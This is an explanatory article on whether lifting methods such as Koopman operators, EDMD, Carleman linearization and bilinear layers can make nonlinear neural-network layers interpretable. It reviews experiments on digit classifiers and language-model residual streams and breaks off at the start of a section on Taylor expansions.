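# Can lifting to linear operators make nonlinear network layers interpretable?

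## Network layers, lifting and linear operators

A neural network computes its output by passing a list of numbers through a sequence of layers. Training adjusts the parameters of those layers, often billions of them, until the outputs are useful, but nobody writes down how the finished network does its job. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work this out from the parameters and the numbers that flow between layers. Ordinary linear algebra is very useful for understanding some parts of a network. It is much less useful for the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a component of nearly every large language model, because an MLP applies a nonlinear function in the middle of its calculation.

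Mathematicians who study dynamical systems, which are systems whose state changes by a fixed rule, have worked on a similar difficulty since the 1930s. One of their answers, called lifting, is to describe the state with more numbers than it needs, chosen so that the rule becomes linear in those numbers. The question here is whether lifting makes an MLP layer shorter to describe and easier to understand.

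### Inside an MLP layer

An MLP layer takes a vector x and returns

W2 σ(W1 x + b1) + b2.

W1 and W2 are matrices of trained weights, b1 and b2 are vectors of trained constants, and σ is a nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately. The entries that come out of σ are the layer's neurons. A common choice of σ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

ReLU(z) = max{0, z}.

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Its graph is two straight lines that meet at a corner, so it is perhaps among the mildest nonlinearities.

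Without σ, the layer would need little interpretation, because it would reduce to (W2 W1) x plus a constant. The entry in row i and column j of W2 W1 would be exactly how much output i rises when input j rises by one. A deep stack of such layers would also reduce to a single matrix and a constant. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) notes that k linear maps of size m by m, applied in turn, can be described with only m² parameters, however large k is, but need km² with ReLUs between them.

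With the ReLU in place, the product of the weight matrices can be badly misleading. For example, suppose a layer has one input and two neurons, W1 has entries 1 and −1, W2 has entries 1 and 1, and the constants are zero. The layer computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the absolute value of x. But W2 W1 is 1 − 1 = 0, so anyone who relied on this product would conclude that the layer always outputs zero.

On any single input, a ReLU keeps some neurons and zeroes the rest, so the layer acts as W2 D (W1 x + b1) + b2, where D is a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros. But D depends on x, and even a small layer of 512 neurons has 2⁵¹² conceivable versions of D. Far fewer occur in practice, though still too many to examine one at a time.

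Many current language models use a gated variant, which applies σ to one of two linear maps of the input and then multiplies the two results entry by entry. This variant has the same difficulty. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) argue in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* that elementwise nonlinearities obscure how weights, inputs and outputs relate.

### Lifting

The function y = x² is nonlinear in x, since doubling x quadruples y. If we instead describe the input by the pair (x, x²), then y = 0·x + 1·x², which is the matrix [0 1] applied to the pair, so y is linear in the pair.

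A lift is a function ψ that turns a layer's input into a (usually longer) list of numbers on which the layer acts, exactly or nearly, as a matrix. Each entry of the list is an observable, and the chosen finite set of observables is a dictionary. *Beyond Carleman Linearization of Nonlinear Dynamical System* (Chen, Motee and Sun, 2025) defines lifting in a similarly general way and treats the Koopman and Carleman methods as well-known instances.

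The squaring still happens, but now as part of computing ψ(x). This is a serious objection, but lifting can still be useful for two reasons. If the lift is simple and fixed in advance (all products of two inputs, for example), then everything specific to one trained layer is in the matrix, which can be analyzed with linear algebra. A good lift can also be useful when the same kind of step happens repeatedly.

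Brunton, Brunton and colleagues (2015), in *Koopman invariant subspaces and finite linear representations of nonlinear dynamical systems*, work through a map that sends x1 to λx1 and sends x2 to μx2 + (λ² − μ)x1². The squared term makes it nonlinear. Add x1² as a third observable, and notice that the map multiplies it by λ². The list (x1, x2, x1²) then changes by the matrix

| | x1 | x2 | x1² |
|---|---|---|---|
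| new x1 | λ | 0 | 0 |
| new x2 | 0 | μ | λ² − μ |
| new x1² | 0 | 0 | λ² |

with no error at all. To apply the nonlinear map a hundred times, one raises this matrix to the hundredth power. The property that makes this work is closure: the map takes the chosen observables to combinations of the same observables, so nothing falls outside the list.

Closure can fail even for simple maps. Under the squaring map, which sends x to x², a dictionary containing x must also contain x², then x⁴, x⁸ and so on, so no finite list of powers that includes x is closed. For a single layer, it is enough that the outputs are linear combinations of the observables, but chaining layers requires full closure. Brunton and colleagues found that exact finite lifts that keep the original variables in the dictionary are rare.

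### The Koopman operator

Bernard Koopman proposed in 1931 to stop tracking the state of a system and to track functions of the state instead. Let F be the nonlinear map, here a layer, and let g be any observable. The Koopman operator K takes g to a new function:

(Kg)(x) = g(F(x)).

Kg is the value of g at the layer's output, written as a function of the layer's input, x. For example, if g picks out the third output, Kg is the formula for the third output in terms of x.

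K is linear. For any numbers a and b and any observables g and h,

K(ag + bh)(x) = a g(F(x)) + b h(F(x)) = a (Kg)(x) + b (Kh)(x).

The proof that K is linear uses no property of F. Brunton, Budišić and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Modern Koopman Theory for Dynamical Systems* that linearity simply follows from the definition. K would be linear whether F were a ReLU layer or a table of random numbers.

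However, K acts on functions. Twenty numbers specify a point in twenty-dimensional space, but no fixed, finite number of them specifies an arbitrary function on that space, so the space of observables has infinitely many dimensions. Sugishita, Kinjo and Ohkubo (2024) explain in *Extraction of nonlinearity in neural networks with Koopman operator* that such an operator cannot be handled numerically. Instead, people choose a finite dictionary and compute a Koopman matrix that approximates K on it, typically by extended dynamic mode decomposition (EDMD), a least-squares fit to examples of inputs and outputs. The matrix need not be square, as Kimura and Ohkubo (2026) point out in *Extraction of linearized models from pre-trained networks via knowledge distillation*, which is convenient when a layer's input and output differ in length.

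When the dictionary has closure, K restricts exactly to a finite matrix. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026), which defines the operator for network layers, uses the standard name for this case, a Koopman-invariant subspace. Otherwise the matrix is an approximation whose accuracy depends on the dictionary and the data. The one-line proof above covers only the infinite operator, so the accuracy of any particular 200-by-200 matrix has to be tested by experiment.

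Carleman linearization uses the powers and products of the variables as its observables, which turns a polynomial system into an infinite linear one. *Fixing Divergence in Carleman Linearization via Analytical Continuation* (2026) explains that the linear system's coefficients follow from the polynomial itself, so they do not need to be fitted to data. Truncation makes the matrix finite by dropping every term above a chosen degree.

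### Lifting and local linearization

A more familiar way to make a nonlinear function linear is to approximate it near one input using the Jacobian, the matrix of its derivatives at that input. For y = x² near x = 3, this gives y ≈ 9 + 6(x − 3). At x = 3.1 the approximation gives 9.6 and the true value is 9.61, but at x = 10 it gives 51 and the true value is 100. The lifted description [0 1] gives the true value at both inputs.

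For a ReLU layer, the linear formula is exact as long as the same neurons stay on, because D does not change. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* extends the idea to whole language models, including Llama 3.3 70B, with a nearly exact linear map for each input. Many of the strongest directions in those maps correspond to concepts related to the model's most likely next token. Local linearization is therefore informative, but it produces a different matrix for every input, and each matrix accounts for only one response.

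Kayal and Dashti (2026), in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, draw the same contrast. A Jacobian, they note, is accurate near one hidden state and changes from input to input, whereas they fit one operator to all of a language model's layer-to-layer steps across every prompt on a topic. (Their operator acts on the hidden states directly, with no added observables, so it shares a lift's ambition to cover many inputs at once without being much of a lift.)

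A lift is meant to hold for all inputs, but any given lift may not. The evidence for a fitted matrix covers only inputs like those used in the fit. There are also theoretical limits. Brunton, Budišić and colleagues discuss the Duffing oscillator, which describes a particle in a landscape with two valleys and has three points of rest. Local linearization works in a small region around each one. Koopman methods can enlarge those regions, but no finite-dimensional linear system has exactly three isolated points of rest, and an expansion that works in one part of the landscape may fail in another.

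### What an interpretation of a layer should do

Producing a matrix doesn't by itself make a layer interpretable, so it helps to define success in advance. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior or achieve other practical goals. Four tests for a single layer fit that definition.

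An interpretation of a layer should match what the layer computes. Researchers can test this by replacing the layer with the description, running the same inputs, and comparing the outputs. The closeness of the match is the description's fidelity. Fidelity differs from the accuracy of the network's final answer, because a digit classifier may still name digits correctly after a substitute has lost much of what the layer computed. Mismatches can also greatly reduce a model's performance. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite a model's internal numbers in terms of a few active features from a large stock. When researchers inserted one with 16 million features into GPT-4, the model's text prediction fell to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

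An explanation of a layer should be shorter than the layer itself. The layer's weights, or a table of its outputs on every possible input, match the layer perfectly but explain nothing. Researchers have measured length in several ways, including parameter counts, bits, and the length of a proof about how the network performs.

A person should be able to understand the parts of an interpretable description. Being short is not enough, since a compressed file is also short. But a description can pass this test by accident. Sharkey and colleagues point out that people can find plausible meanings for arbitrarily chosen directions in a network. In one study, annotators gave the same direction in the language model BERT very different meanings, depending on which dataset the examples came from.

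The description should also predict what happens when someone alters the network, for example by switching off a neuron or pushing the activations in some direction. A matrix that merely reproduces past outputs can fail this test, because many different mechanisms produce the same outputs on a fixed set of data. The tests also conflict with each other, since a larger dictionary usually matches the layer better but is longer and harder to read.

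### Why nonlinearities get the attention

In Daniel Filan's 2025 interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Jason Gross, who works on mechanistic interpretability and software verification, discussed attempts to compress explanations of small networks. Gross said that "the hardest parts of the network to compress seem to be the non-linearities". Multiplying out matrices is manageable even in large models, Gross said, but when there are nonlinearities between the matrices, one has to consider all the ways those nonlinearities might interact. Gross agreed with Filan's suggestion that this is much the same as running the network on every input.

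The remark is based on toy models, such as networks that pick the largest of a few numbers or do modular arithmetic, and Gross hedged it with "seem". But others who work on larger models report a similar gap. Sparse autoencoders describe the activations that enter and leave a layer, but Sharkey and colleagues and Pearce and colleagues criticize such tools for not explaining how the layer's weights turn the input activations into the output activations.

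Yip and colleagues call the compression of MLP layers an open problem, and they solved one case of it, for a network that adds two numbers modulo 59. They showed that the network's neurons behave like the rectangles used to estimate the area under a curve, so that the MLP approximates an integral with a known formula. The result depended on a trigonometric identity suited to that task, and there is little reason to expect a similar identity for a layer in a language model. A general procedure that turned any MLP layer into a readable matrix would be much more valuable.

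There are roughly three approaches to making nonlinear layers interpretable by lifting, and one skeptical view. The first approach fits a matrix to a fixed dictionary of features. Sugishita and colleagues do this for the middle layers of a digit classifier, and *Representing Neural Network Layers as Linear Operations via Koopman Operator Theory* (Aswani, Jabari and Shafique, 2026) does it for a nonlinear layer of a pretrained MLP. The second expands the layer in polynomials, so that each coefficient belongs to a specific product of inputs. Pearce and colleagues make this expansion exact by building layers that compute only pairwise products. The third learns the lift. *Koopman Autoencoders Learn Neural Representation Dynamics* (Aswani and Jabari, 2026) trains an autoencoder to find coordinates in which the network's internal transformations become linear. The skeptical view is that lifting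 only relabels the problem, because every map is linear in enough observables and the nonlinearity inside the lifting map ψ still has to be explained.

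## The case for fitting a linear operator to a trained layer

The charge of relabeling would be hard to answer if trained layers made full use of their nonlinearity. Researchers who fit Koopman matrices suspect that the layers often don't. A network with many ReLUs can represent extremely complicated functions, but recognizing handwritten digits may take very little of that capacity. Sugishita and colleagues ask whether a trained network uses its nonlinearity fully or would perform well enough with only part of it. If the nonlinearity did nothing, the layers would reduce to a single matrix, which nobody expects of a useful network. But if a trained network is fairly close to linear, a short dictionary could hold all the nonlinearity it uses, and linear algebra could handle the rest.

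Data alone are also enough to find the matrix. Koopman methods are popular in fields like fluid dynamics, where people can often measure a system without having usable equations for it. Aswani and colleagues see a similar situation in neural networks, where training doesn't produce an explicit formula that anyone can study, but data are plentiful. Anyone who has the network can run it on thousands of inputs and record the numbers that enter and leave any layer, with no measurement noise. Because the fit doesn't use the layer's weights, the same procedure works for any activation function and for several layers at once.

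### How EDMD finds the matrix

Williams, Kevrekidis and Rowley published EDMD in 2015. Suppose F, the part of the network to be replaced, takes in D numbers and outputs D numbers. The procedure has four steps.

1. Collect input-output pairs. Run the network on M inputs. For each one, record the state x just before F and the state y = F(x) just after it.
2. Apply the dictionary. Choose L observables and evaluate all of them on each x, which gives a row of L numbers. Stack the M rows into a matrix Φ(X). Do the same with the outputs to get Φ(Y).
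3. Solve for K. Find the L-by-L matrix K that makes Φ(X)K as close as possible to Φ(Y), in the sense of the smallest total squared error. The solution is K = Φ(X)†Φ(Y), where † denotes the pseudo-inverse, which does the job of an inverse for matrices that may not have one.
4. Read the state back out. K predicts the observables of the output, but the next layer of the network needs the output itself. If the dictionary includes the original variables, their predicted values are already in the list, and one simply keeps those columns of K. Otherwise, one needs a matrix B that recovers x from its observables, and the prediction for the output uses KB in place of K.

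A single ReLU is small enough to do by hand. Take the dictionary (1, x, x²) and three inputs, −1, 0 and 1, for which the ReLU returns 0, 0 and 1. The rows of Φ(X) are (1, −1, 1), (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1). The rows of Φ(Y) are (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1). Solving for K gives

| | new 1 | new x | new x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| x² | 0 | ½ | ½ |

The middle column, which is the one to keep, approximates ReLU(x) as ½x + ½x². This is exact at all three inputs, but it gives 3 at x = 2, where the true value is 2, and 1 at x = −2, where the true value is 0. With thousands of inputs, no parabola would pass through every point, so EDMD would return the one with the smallest total squared error on those inputs.

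Step 3 is ordinary linear regression, which is a large part of the method's appeal. It needs no training run or learning rate, and it can't get stuck at a poor solution. The same data and dictionary always give the same matrix. The difficult choices are all in step 2. Sugishita and colleagues note that L usually has to be much larger than D for the approximation to be good.

Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) is an older, simpler method that amounts to EDMD without a lift. Its observables are the variables themselves, so it finds the single matrix that best maps x to y. It is a useful baseline because a lift that does no better than DMD has added nothing.

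### Replacing every nonlinear layer of a digit classifier

Sugishita and colleagues tried EDMD on a network that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The network passes each image's 784 pixels through five middle layers of 20 neurons each to 10 outputs, one per digit. They left the ReLU out of the first middle layer and the output layer, so everything nonlinear happens between the first middle layer and the last. Both have 20 neurons, which suits EDMD because the standard method requires states of equal length before and after. They then replaced all four ReLU layers with one fitted matrix.

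They first checked how much nonlinearity the stretch contains. Their dictionary included every product in which each of the 20 variables has a power of at most N, and they raised N from 1 to 4. At N = 2 the dictionary already has about 3.5 billion observables, so they used a compressed format called a tensor train to make the calculation possible. With 10,000 pairs for fitting and 100 for testing, N = 3 already gave roughly adequate predictions. They took this to suggest that the network doesn't need higher-order nonlinearity for this task.

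I would not rely on that check, and neither do they. They acknowledge that a term can have a high total degree even when each variable in it has a low power. Even at N = 2, the dictionary contains the product of all 20 squared variables, which has degree 40.

Their main experiment therefore used dictionaries with a cap on the total degree, which is a much stricter test of whether limited nonlinearity is enough. They fitted each matrix on 58,052 images that the original network had classified correctly, and tested the modified network on 10,000 others. They also tried a dictionary of radial basis functions. Each function, exp(−ε‖x − c‖²), is largest when the state x is at a center c and decreases with distance. They picked the centers at random from the recorded states and kept the original variables in the dictionary.

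| Dictionary | Observables | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Monomials up to degree 1 | 21 | 79.71% |
| Monomials up to degree 2 | 231 | 93.54% |
| Radial basis functions | 231 | 94.69% |
| Monomials up to degree 3 | 1,771 | 95.67% |
| Radial basis functions | 1,771 | 96.01% |
| Original network | – | 95.62% |

The first row is the baseline. Its dictionary contains only a constant and the 20 variables, so the modified network is one linear formula (plus a constant) from pixels to outputs. It loses 15.9 percentage points. Adding the 210 squares and pairwise products recovers 13.8 of them, and the cubic terms recover the rest. This is probably the best evidence that trained networks use only limited nonlinearity. Sugishita and colleagues also found that about ten of the 20 possible singular values were enough to approximate the fitted map, so the map mostly varies along about ten directions. They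 saw similar behavior when they repeated their compression experiments on Fashion MNIST, a harder collection of clothing images.

The fifth row's accuracy, 96.01%, is higher than the original network's 95.62%, but accuracy alone doesn't show that this fit is better than the cubic dictionary's, which scored 95.67%. A perfect copy of the middle layers would score exactly 95.62%, so the copy in the fifth row must disagree with the original on at least 39 test images. This may be because the fit used only images that the original got right, so it had no examples of the original's mistakes to reproduce. The final answer also depends only on which of the ten outputs is largest, and Sugishita and colleagues found that it can stay correct when several of the predicted numbers inside the network are clearly off.

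Limited nonlinearity is also easy to find on MNIST, where a purely linear imitation gets four out of five answers right and the nonlinear part adds little. The experiment shows that a short dictionary can be enough for a trained network, but it gives little idea of how often one will be.

### Replacing one layer at a time

Aswani and colleagues wanted a method that works on individual layers. They point out that replacing all the middle layers together restricts the choice of architecture, and that Sugishita and colleagues relied mainly on monomials. Their lift instead uses delay coordinates, which stack several successive states of a system into one vector.

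A pendulum shows why this can help. Its position at one moment doesn't determine its position at the next, because it could be swinging either way. But two successive positions do determine the next one. For a gentle swing the rule is even linear:

x(k+1) = 2 cos(ω) x(k) − x(k−1),

where ω depends on how far the swing advances between measurements. No single number can be multiplied by the current position to give the next position every time, but a 2-by-2 matrix acting on the last two positions predicts the motion perfectly. Delay coordinates need no list of products or bumps, and the only choice is how many states to stack.

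A network layer has no such history because it acts on its input only once. Aswani and colleagues therefore create one. To replace a layer F1, they freeze the trained network and insert ten new Linear+ReLU layers between F1 and the layer before it, F0. They then train only the new layers, aiming for F1 to give the same output as it did in the original network. Removing the new layers restores the original network exactly.

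Each input now produces a trajectory of twelve states: the output of F0, the outputs of the ten new layers, and the output of F1. These must all have the same length. If F1 shrinks its input from 32 numbers to 16, for instance, they fill the 16 missing places with a negative number such as −1, which a ReLU can never produce. They collect trajectories from hundreds of inputs, stack successive states with a delay of 10, and apply DMD to the stacked vectors. To replace F1, they give the fitted model the first eleven states and use its prediction of the twelfth. (Ten of those eleven states come out of the inserted layers, so the modified network still needs their ReLUs in order to run.)

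They tested this on MNIST and on a smaller task called Yin-Yang, in which a network takes the two coordinates of a point and predicts which half of the yin-yang symbol contains it. The layers they replaced in the Yin-Yang network were tiny, taking 8 numbers to 6, 6 to 4, and 4 to 3. The table gives the whole network's accuracy after one hidden layer was replaced.

| Task | First layer replaced | Second layer replaced | Third layer replaced | Original |
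|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin-Yang | 91.3% | 75.8% | 97.3% | 98.4% |
| MNIST | 92.04% | 94.81% | 95.80% | 97.20% |

Five of the six replacements keep the accuracy above 90%. The sixth, on Yin-Yang, lowers it to 75.8%. Yin-Yang has two classes, so guessing would be right about half the time, and the replacement removed roughly half of the network's gain over guessing. Inserting the ten layers had barely changed the network's accuracy, so Aswani and colleagues attribute the loss to the DMD step, perhaps because its settings were poorly chosen. They also suggest that accuracy drops more when the replaced layer is more complex, which would make the second layer the most complex and the third the simplest.

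That suggestion is plausible but hard to confirm from these numbers. Errors in early layers pass through more of the network than errors in later ones, which could explain the steady improvement from the first layer to the third on MNIST. It can't explain why the second Yin-Yang layer did worse than the first, but with only one network per task, an unlucky fit is also possible.

The 2024 preprint reports some details of the MNIST experiment inconsistently. It describes the network as 784-256-32-16-10 in the main text and as 784-256-128-64-32-10 in the appendix, so the widths of the replaced layers are unclear. For the first hidden layer with a delay of 10 and 500 trajectories, it gives 90.21% in one place and 92.04% in another, so differences of a point or two should carry little weight. Aswani and colleagues kept the headline comparison, 95.8% against 97.2%, in the abstract of their 2026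 published version.

The effect of the delay is far larger than these discrepancies. When they reduced the delay from 10 to 1, which leaves little or no history to stack, MNIST accuracy fell from 92.04% to 66.66% for the first layer and from 95.80% to 28.22% for the third. The number of trajectories also mattered, since the first layer's replacement reached only 83.24% with a delay of 10 when they fitted it to 50 trajectories. They conclude that delay coordinates are a simple and highly effective lift for a network layer.

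The poor results at a delay of 1 may be due more to the inserted layers than to the nonlinearity of the layer under study. DMD fits a single matrix to every step of the trajectory, and in this setup the steps come from eleven different layers. With a delay of 10, the stacked states carry much more information about where in the trajectory the prediction falls than they do with a delay of 1. A plain linear map fitted only to the inputs and outputs of the layer under study would be a more informative baseline. Sugishita and colleagues' 21-observable dictionary plays that role in their experiment, which makes their improvement from 79.71% to 95.67% easier to interpret.

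### Koopman methods for training and generalization

Much of the research connecting Koopman operators with neural networks isn't about layers or how to interpret them. In Dogra and Redman's *Optimizing Neural Networks via Koopman Operator Theory* (2020), the dynamical system is the training process, with the weights as its state and one step of optimization as its map. They predict how the weights will change over a stretch of training, in the hope of making training faster, but a linear model of those changes doesn't explain what the finished weights compute. Aswani and colleagues group this paper with work by Mohr, Manojlović and others, and AIMdyn's *Shedding Light on the Blackbox* (2025) describes related efforts to choose which parameters to remove from a network. Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) use Koopman operators to represent the composition of layers and bound how much worse a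 network may do on new data than on its training data. The bound depends on the norm and determinant of each weight matrix.

### Fits to transformers

Transformers, the networks behind large language models, are in one respect easier to treat as dynamical systems than the classifiers above. Each layer contains an attention step, which moves information between tokens (words or word fragments), and usually an MLP. Both add their results to a running vector called the residual stream. This vector has the same length at every depth, so its successive values already form a trajectory for each input, without inserted layers or padded vectors.

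Kayal and Dashti fitted DMD to such trajectories in seven Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Their prompts were 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions. In the 36-layer Qwen2.5-3B, one matrix per subject predicted the next layer's state from the current one with an average error of 18.4% of that state's size. The matrix explained about 99% of the variance through most of the network's depth, but only 73% in the last step and none in the first, where the model turns its raw token vectors into a working state. The other six models showed a similar pattern, and Kayal and Dashti conclude that the interior of a transformer is nearly linear from layer to layer.

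Much of this accuracy comes from the residual stream, so it supports the limited-nonlinearity view less strongly than it seems to. Each layer adds a fairly small update to a large vector, so even predicting no change does well. When Kayal and Dashti checked this on five subjects, predicting no change gave an error of 24.5%, and DMD reduced it to 19.0%.

In *Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability*, Kim, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) use a measure that accounts for this by dividing the error of the fit by the size of the layer's update. The same ratio for Kayal and Dashti's two averages is 19.0/24.5, or about 0.78. By that rough measure, the fitted matrix removes only about a fifth of the error from ignoring the layers. The averages include the first and last steps, which are badly fitted, so the fit may be better at the interior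 steps. Still, an interpretation of a layer has to explain its update, and a high score for predicting the whole residual stream is weak evidence that the fitted matrix does so.

Kayal and Dashti also tried a genuine lift, using a kernel method that works implicitly with a very large dictionary of Gaussian bumps. It did much worse than plain DMD. The best of ten settings had an error of 64%, and six had errors above 100%, which is worse than predicting zero for every entry. They reasonably used the linear version for the rest of their work. But errors that large suggest a problem with this particular lift, and other lifts might still help. A Gaussian kernel alone can match the fitting data worse than a plain linear fit does. Sugishita and colleagues ruled this out by keeping the original variables alongside their bumps, which made the linear fit a special case of their model.

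Other fits to transformers have had different aims. Kim and colleagues fitted a separate DMD matrix to each layer before training and used the eigenvalues to predict whether training would fail. Their best indicator separated failing runs from successful ones almost perfectly (an AUROC of 0.995, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), but the matrices describe untrained networks. For vision transformers, which process images, Kayal and Dashti cite a 2026 study by Aswani and Jabari that tests whether the model can be compressed by replacing several consecutive blocks with a low-rank linear operator. *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in Vision Transformers* (2025) applies DMD to averages over groups of tokens, fitting one matrix per group across all depth steps.

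Some closely related work finds linear structure without a lift, or uses a lift without looking inside the model. *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (2026) reports that a 32-dimensional linear surrogate almost perfectly reproduces how sensitive GPT-2-large's final output is to small additions at each layer. The agreement improves with model size, but the surrogates hold within a given context, so they resemble local linearization more than a lift meant for all inputs. *Using Composition Operators to Linearize LLM Semantic Transformations* (2026) studies the map from prompt to response with a generalization of the Koopman operator that lets inputs and outputs belong to different spaces.

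Dhor and Chen come closer to isolating the MLP in *Intrinsic Structure*. They follow the residual stream at one token position and treat whatever attention brings in from other positions as an external input, u. The MLP then supplies the system's own nonlinear dynamics. With Ψ for the dictionary, they fit two matrices, A and B, so that

Ψ(next state) ≈ A Ψ(current state) + B u.

They did this for GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B-Base, with between 100,000 and a million samples. They also proved that if the dictionary has closure, the error in the eigenvalues of the fitted A shrinks as one over the square root of the number of samples, so four times as much data halves the error. The measured exponent on Qwen3-8B-Base was −0.506, close to the predicted −0.5. The eigenvalues also converged on the two smaller models, but more slowly than predicted. Closure is a demanding assumption, and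 without it more data will only bring the fit closer to the best matrix for the chosen dictionary, which may still be a poor one.

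## The case for lifting with polynomials

EDMD works with any dictionary, but another group of researchers prefers one made of the inputs and their products, such as x1, x2, x1² and x1x2. The coefficients in this lift are easy to interpret. For example, a large coefficient on x3x7 in the formula for an output means that inputs 3 and 7 act on that output jointly. A coefficient on a Gaussian bump around a randomly chosen recorded state is much harder to interpret.

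For some layers, algebra also gives the coefficients directly from the weights, without any data. The resulting formula is exact, so it holds for every input, unlike a fitted matrix.

Polynomials appeal partly because each is one formula for the whole input space, whereas a ReLU network uses different linear formulas in different regions. *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (2026) argues that this piecewise structure entangles the network's representations, so that changing weights to suppress one behavior risks damaging others.

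### Carleman linearization step by step

Torsten Carleman introduced the polynomial lift in 1932, for differential equations. Forets and Pouly (2018), in *Explicit Error Bounds for Carleman Linearization*, set it out for systems of the form

x' = F1 x + F2 (x⊗x).

Here x is a list of n numbers and x' is its rate of change. The tensor product x⊗x contains all n² products of two entries of x, which for n = 2 are (x1², x1x2, x2x1, x2²). F1 is an n-by-n matrix and F2 is an n-by-n² matrix. Stopping at quadratic terms loses little generality, because treating some of the products as new variables turns any polynomial system into a quadratic one.

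The right-hand side is already linear in x and x⊗x together. But to follow the system over time, one also needs to know how x⊗x changes. The product rule gives

(x⊗x)' = x'⊗x + x⊗x'.

Substituting the equation for x' gives

(x⊗x)' = (F1⊗I + I⊗F1)(x⊗x) + (F2⊗I + I⊗F2)(x⊗x⊗x),

where I is the identity matrix. So the pairs depend on pairs and triples. By the same argument, the triples depend on triples and fourfold products, and the chain never ends. Write y_i for the product of i copies of x, so that y_1 is x and y_2 is x⊗x. For every i,

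y_i' = A(i,i) y_i + A(i,i+1) y_(i+1).

The matrix A(i,i) is a sum of i terms, each with F1 in one of the i positions and I in all the others. A(i,i+1) is the same sum with F2 in place of F1. Stacking all the equations gives one infinite matrix:

| | y_1 | y_2 | y_3 | y_4 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y_1' | A(1,1) | A(1,2) | 0 | 0 | … |
| y_2' | 0 | A(2,2) | A(2,3) | 0 | … |
| y_3' | 0 | 0 | A(3,3) | A(3,4) | … |
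| y_4' | 0 | 0 | 0 | A(4,4) | … |

Truncating at degree 3 keeps the first three rows and columns. The only block this removes from those rows is A(3,4), so only the equation for y_3 loses a term. The resulting error in y_3 reaches y_2 through A(2,3), and then x through A(1,2).

A system with one variable shows the effect. Take x' = −x + x², for which the rate of change of xⁱ is −i xⁱ + i xⁱ⁺¹. Truncated at degree 3, the matrix is

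| | x | x² | x³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x' | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| (x²)' | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| (x³)' | 0 | 0 | −3 |

If x starts at 0.5, its true value after one unit of time is 0.269. Truncating at degree 1 gives 0.184, at degree 2 gives 0.242, and at degree 3 gives 0.260. The approximation improves quickly because x stays well below 1, where high powers are small. Forets and Pouly prove bounds on the error for the general case.

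Every entry of the Carleman matrix comes from F1 and F2. Polynomial methods for network layers try to keep this property.

### Bilinear layers

Some layers are polynomials already. A bilinear layer is the gated layer of current language models with the nonlinear function removed. With an output matrix P, it computes

y = P((Wx) ⊙ (Vx)),

where ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, pointed out that such a layer, though nonlinear in x, needs only linear operations and a third-order tensor, which is a block of numbers with three indices. To see why, look at a single neuron a. It computes the product of two sums, ∑ᵢ W_ai xᵢ and ∑ⱼ V_aj xⱼ. Multiplying these out and applying P gives, for output k,

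y_k = ∑ᵢ ∑ⱼ B_kij xᵢxⱼ, where B_kij = ∑ₐ P_ka W_ai V_aj.

Pearce and colleagues also flatten B into a matrix with one row per output and one column per pair of inputs, so that y = B(x⊗x) holds exactly for every input. This is a degree-2 lift, and B corresponds to F2 in Carleman's equation. The connection is mathematical, and neither Sharkey nor Pearce and colleagues claim it, since they reach the tensor by multiplying out the layer. Biases can be included by appending a constant 1 to the input, which makes the list of products contain the constant, each input by itself, and all the pairs.

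The tensor can be clearer than the weights it comes from. A neuron with weights (1, 1) in W and (1, −1) in V computes (x1 + x2)(x1 − x2) = x1² − x2². The inputs don't interact, although they seem to because both weight vectors involve both inputs. In the raw tensor, x1x2 has coefficient −1 and x2x1 has coefficient 1. Since these are the same product, only their average matters, and here it is zero. Pearce and colleagues average every such pair of coefficients, which removes this kind of false interaction without changing what the layer computes.

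Sharkey also offers a reason why this works so much better than with a ReLU. One can write a ReLU layer, before its output matrix, as m(x) ⊙ (Wx), where m(x) lists the diagonal entries of D, the ones and zeros that mark which neurons are on. Explaining the layer requires explaining m(x), but in general the only way to find m(x) is to run the layer and see which neurons are on, so the explanation is circular. In a bilinear layer, the corresponding factor is Vx, a linear function of the input. Sharkey concludes that bilinear layers build their outputs from pairwise interactions between input features, while in standard MLPs all the features interact at once in a way that doesn't seem to decompose.

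The argument assumes that people can understand large linear maps. Sharkey acknowledges this and adds that if they can't, mechanistic interpretability has little hope anyway.

The drawback is that someone has to train the model with bilinear layers. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, therefore describes bilinear MLPs as imposing their structure on the model. Performance seems to suffer only a little. Sharkey cites experiments by Noam Shazeer on models of about 120 million parameters, in which bilinear layers did at least as well per parameter as standard ReLU layers and only slightly worse than SwiGLU, the gated layer that many current models use. Pearce and colleagues found equal loss for equal training time and marginally worse loss for equal data. But neither result helps anyone interpret an existing model that contains a nonlinearity.

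### Taylor expansions, layer by layer

Layers that use ReLU, tanh or SwiGLU aren't polynomials, so they have to be approximated before they can be lifted with products of inputs. *NN2Poly* (Morala, Cifuentes and colleagues, 2021) does this with Taylor expansions, which replace a smooth function near some point with a polynomial that has the same value and derivatives there. For example, tanh(u) is approximately u − u³/3 near zero.

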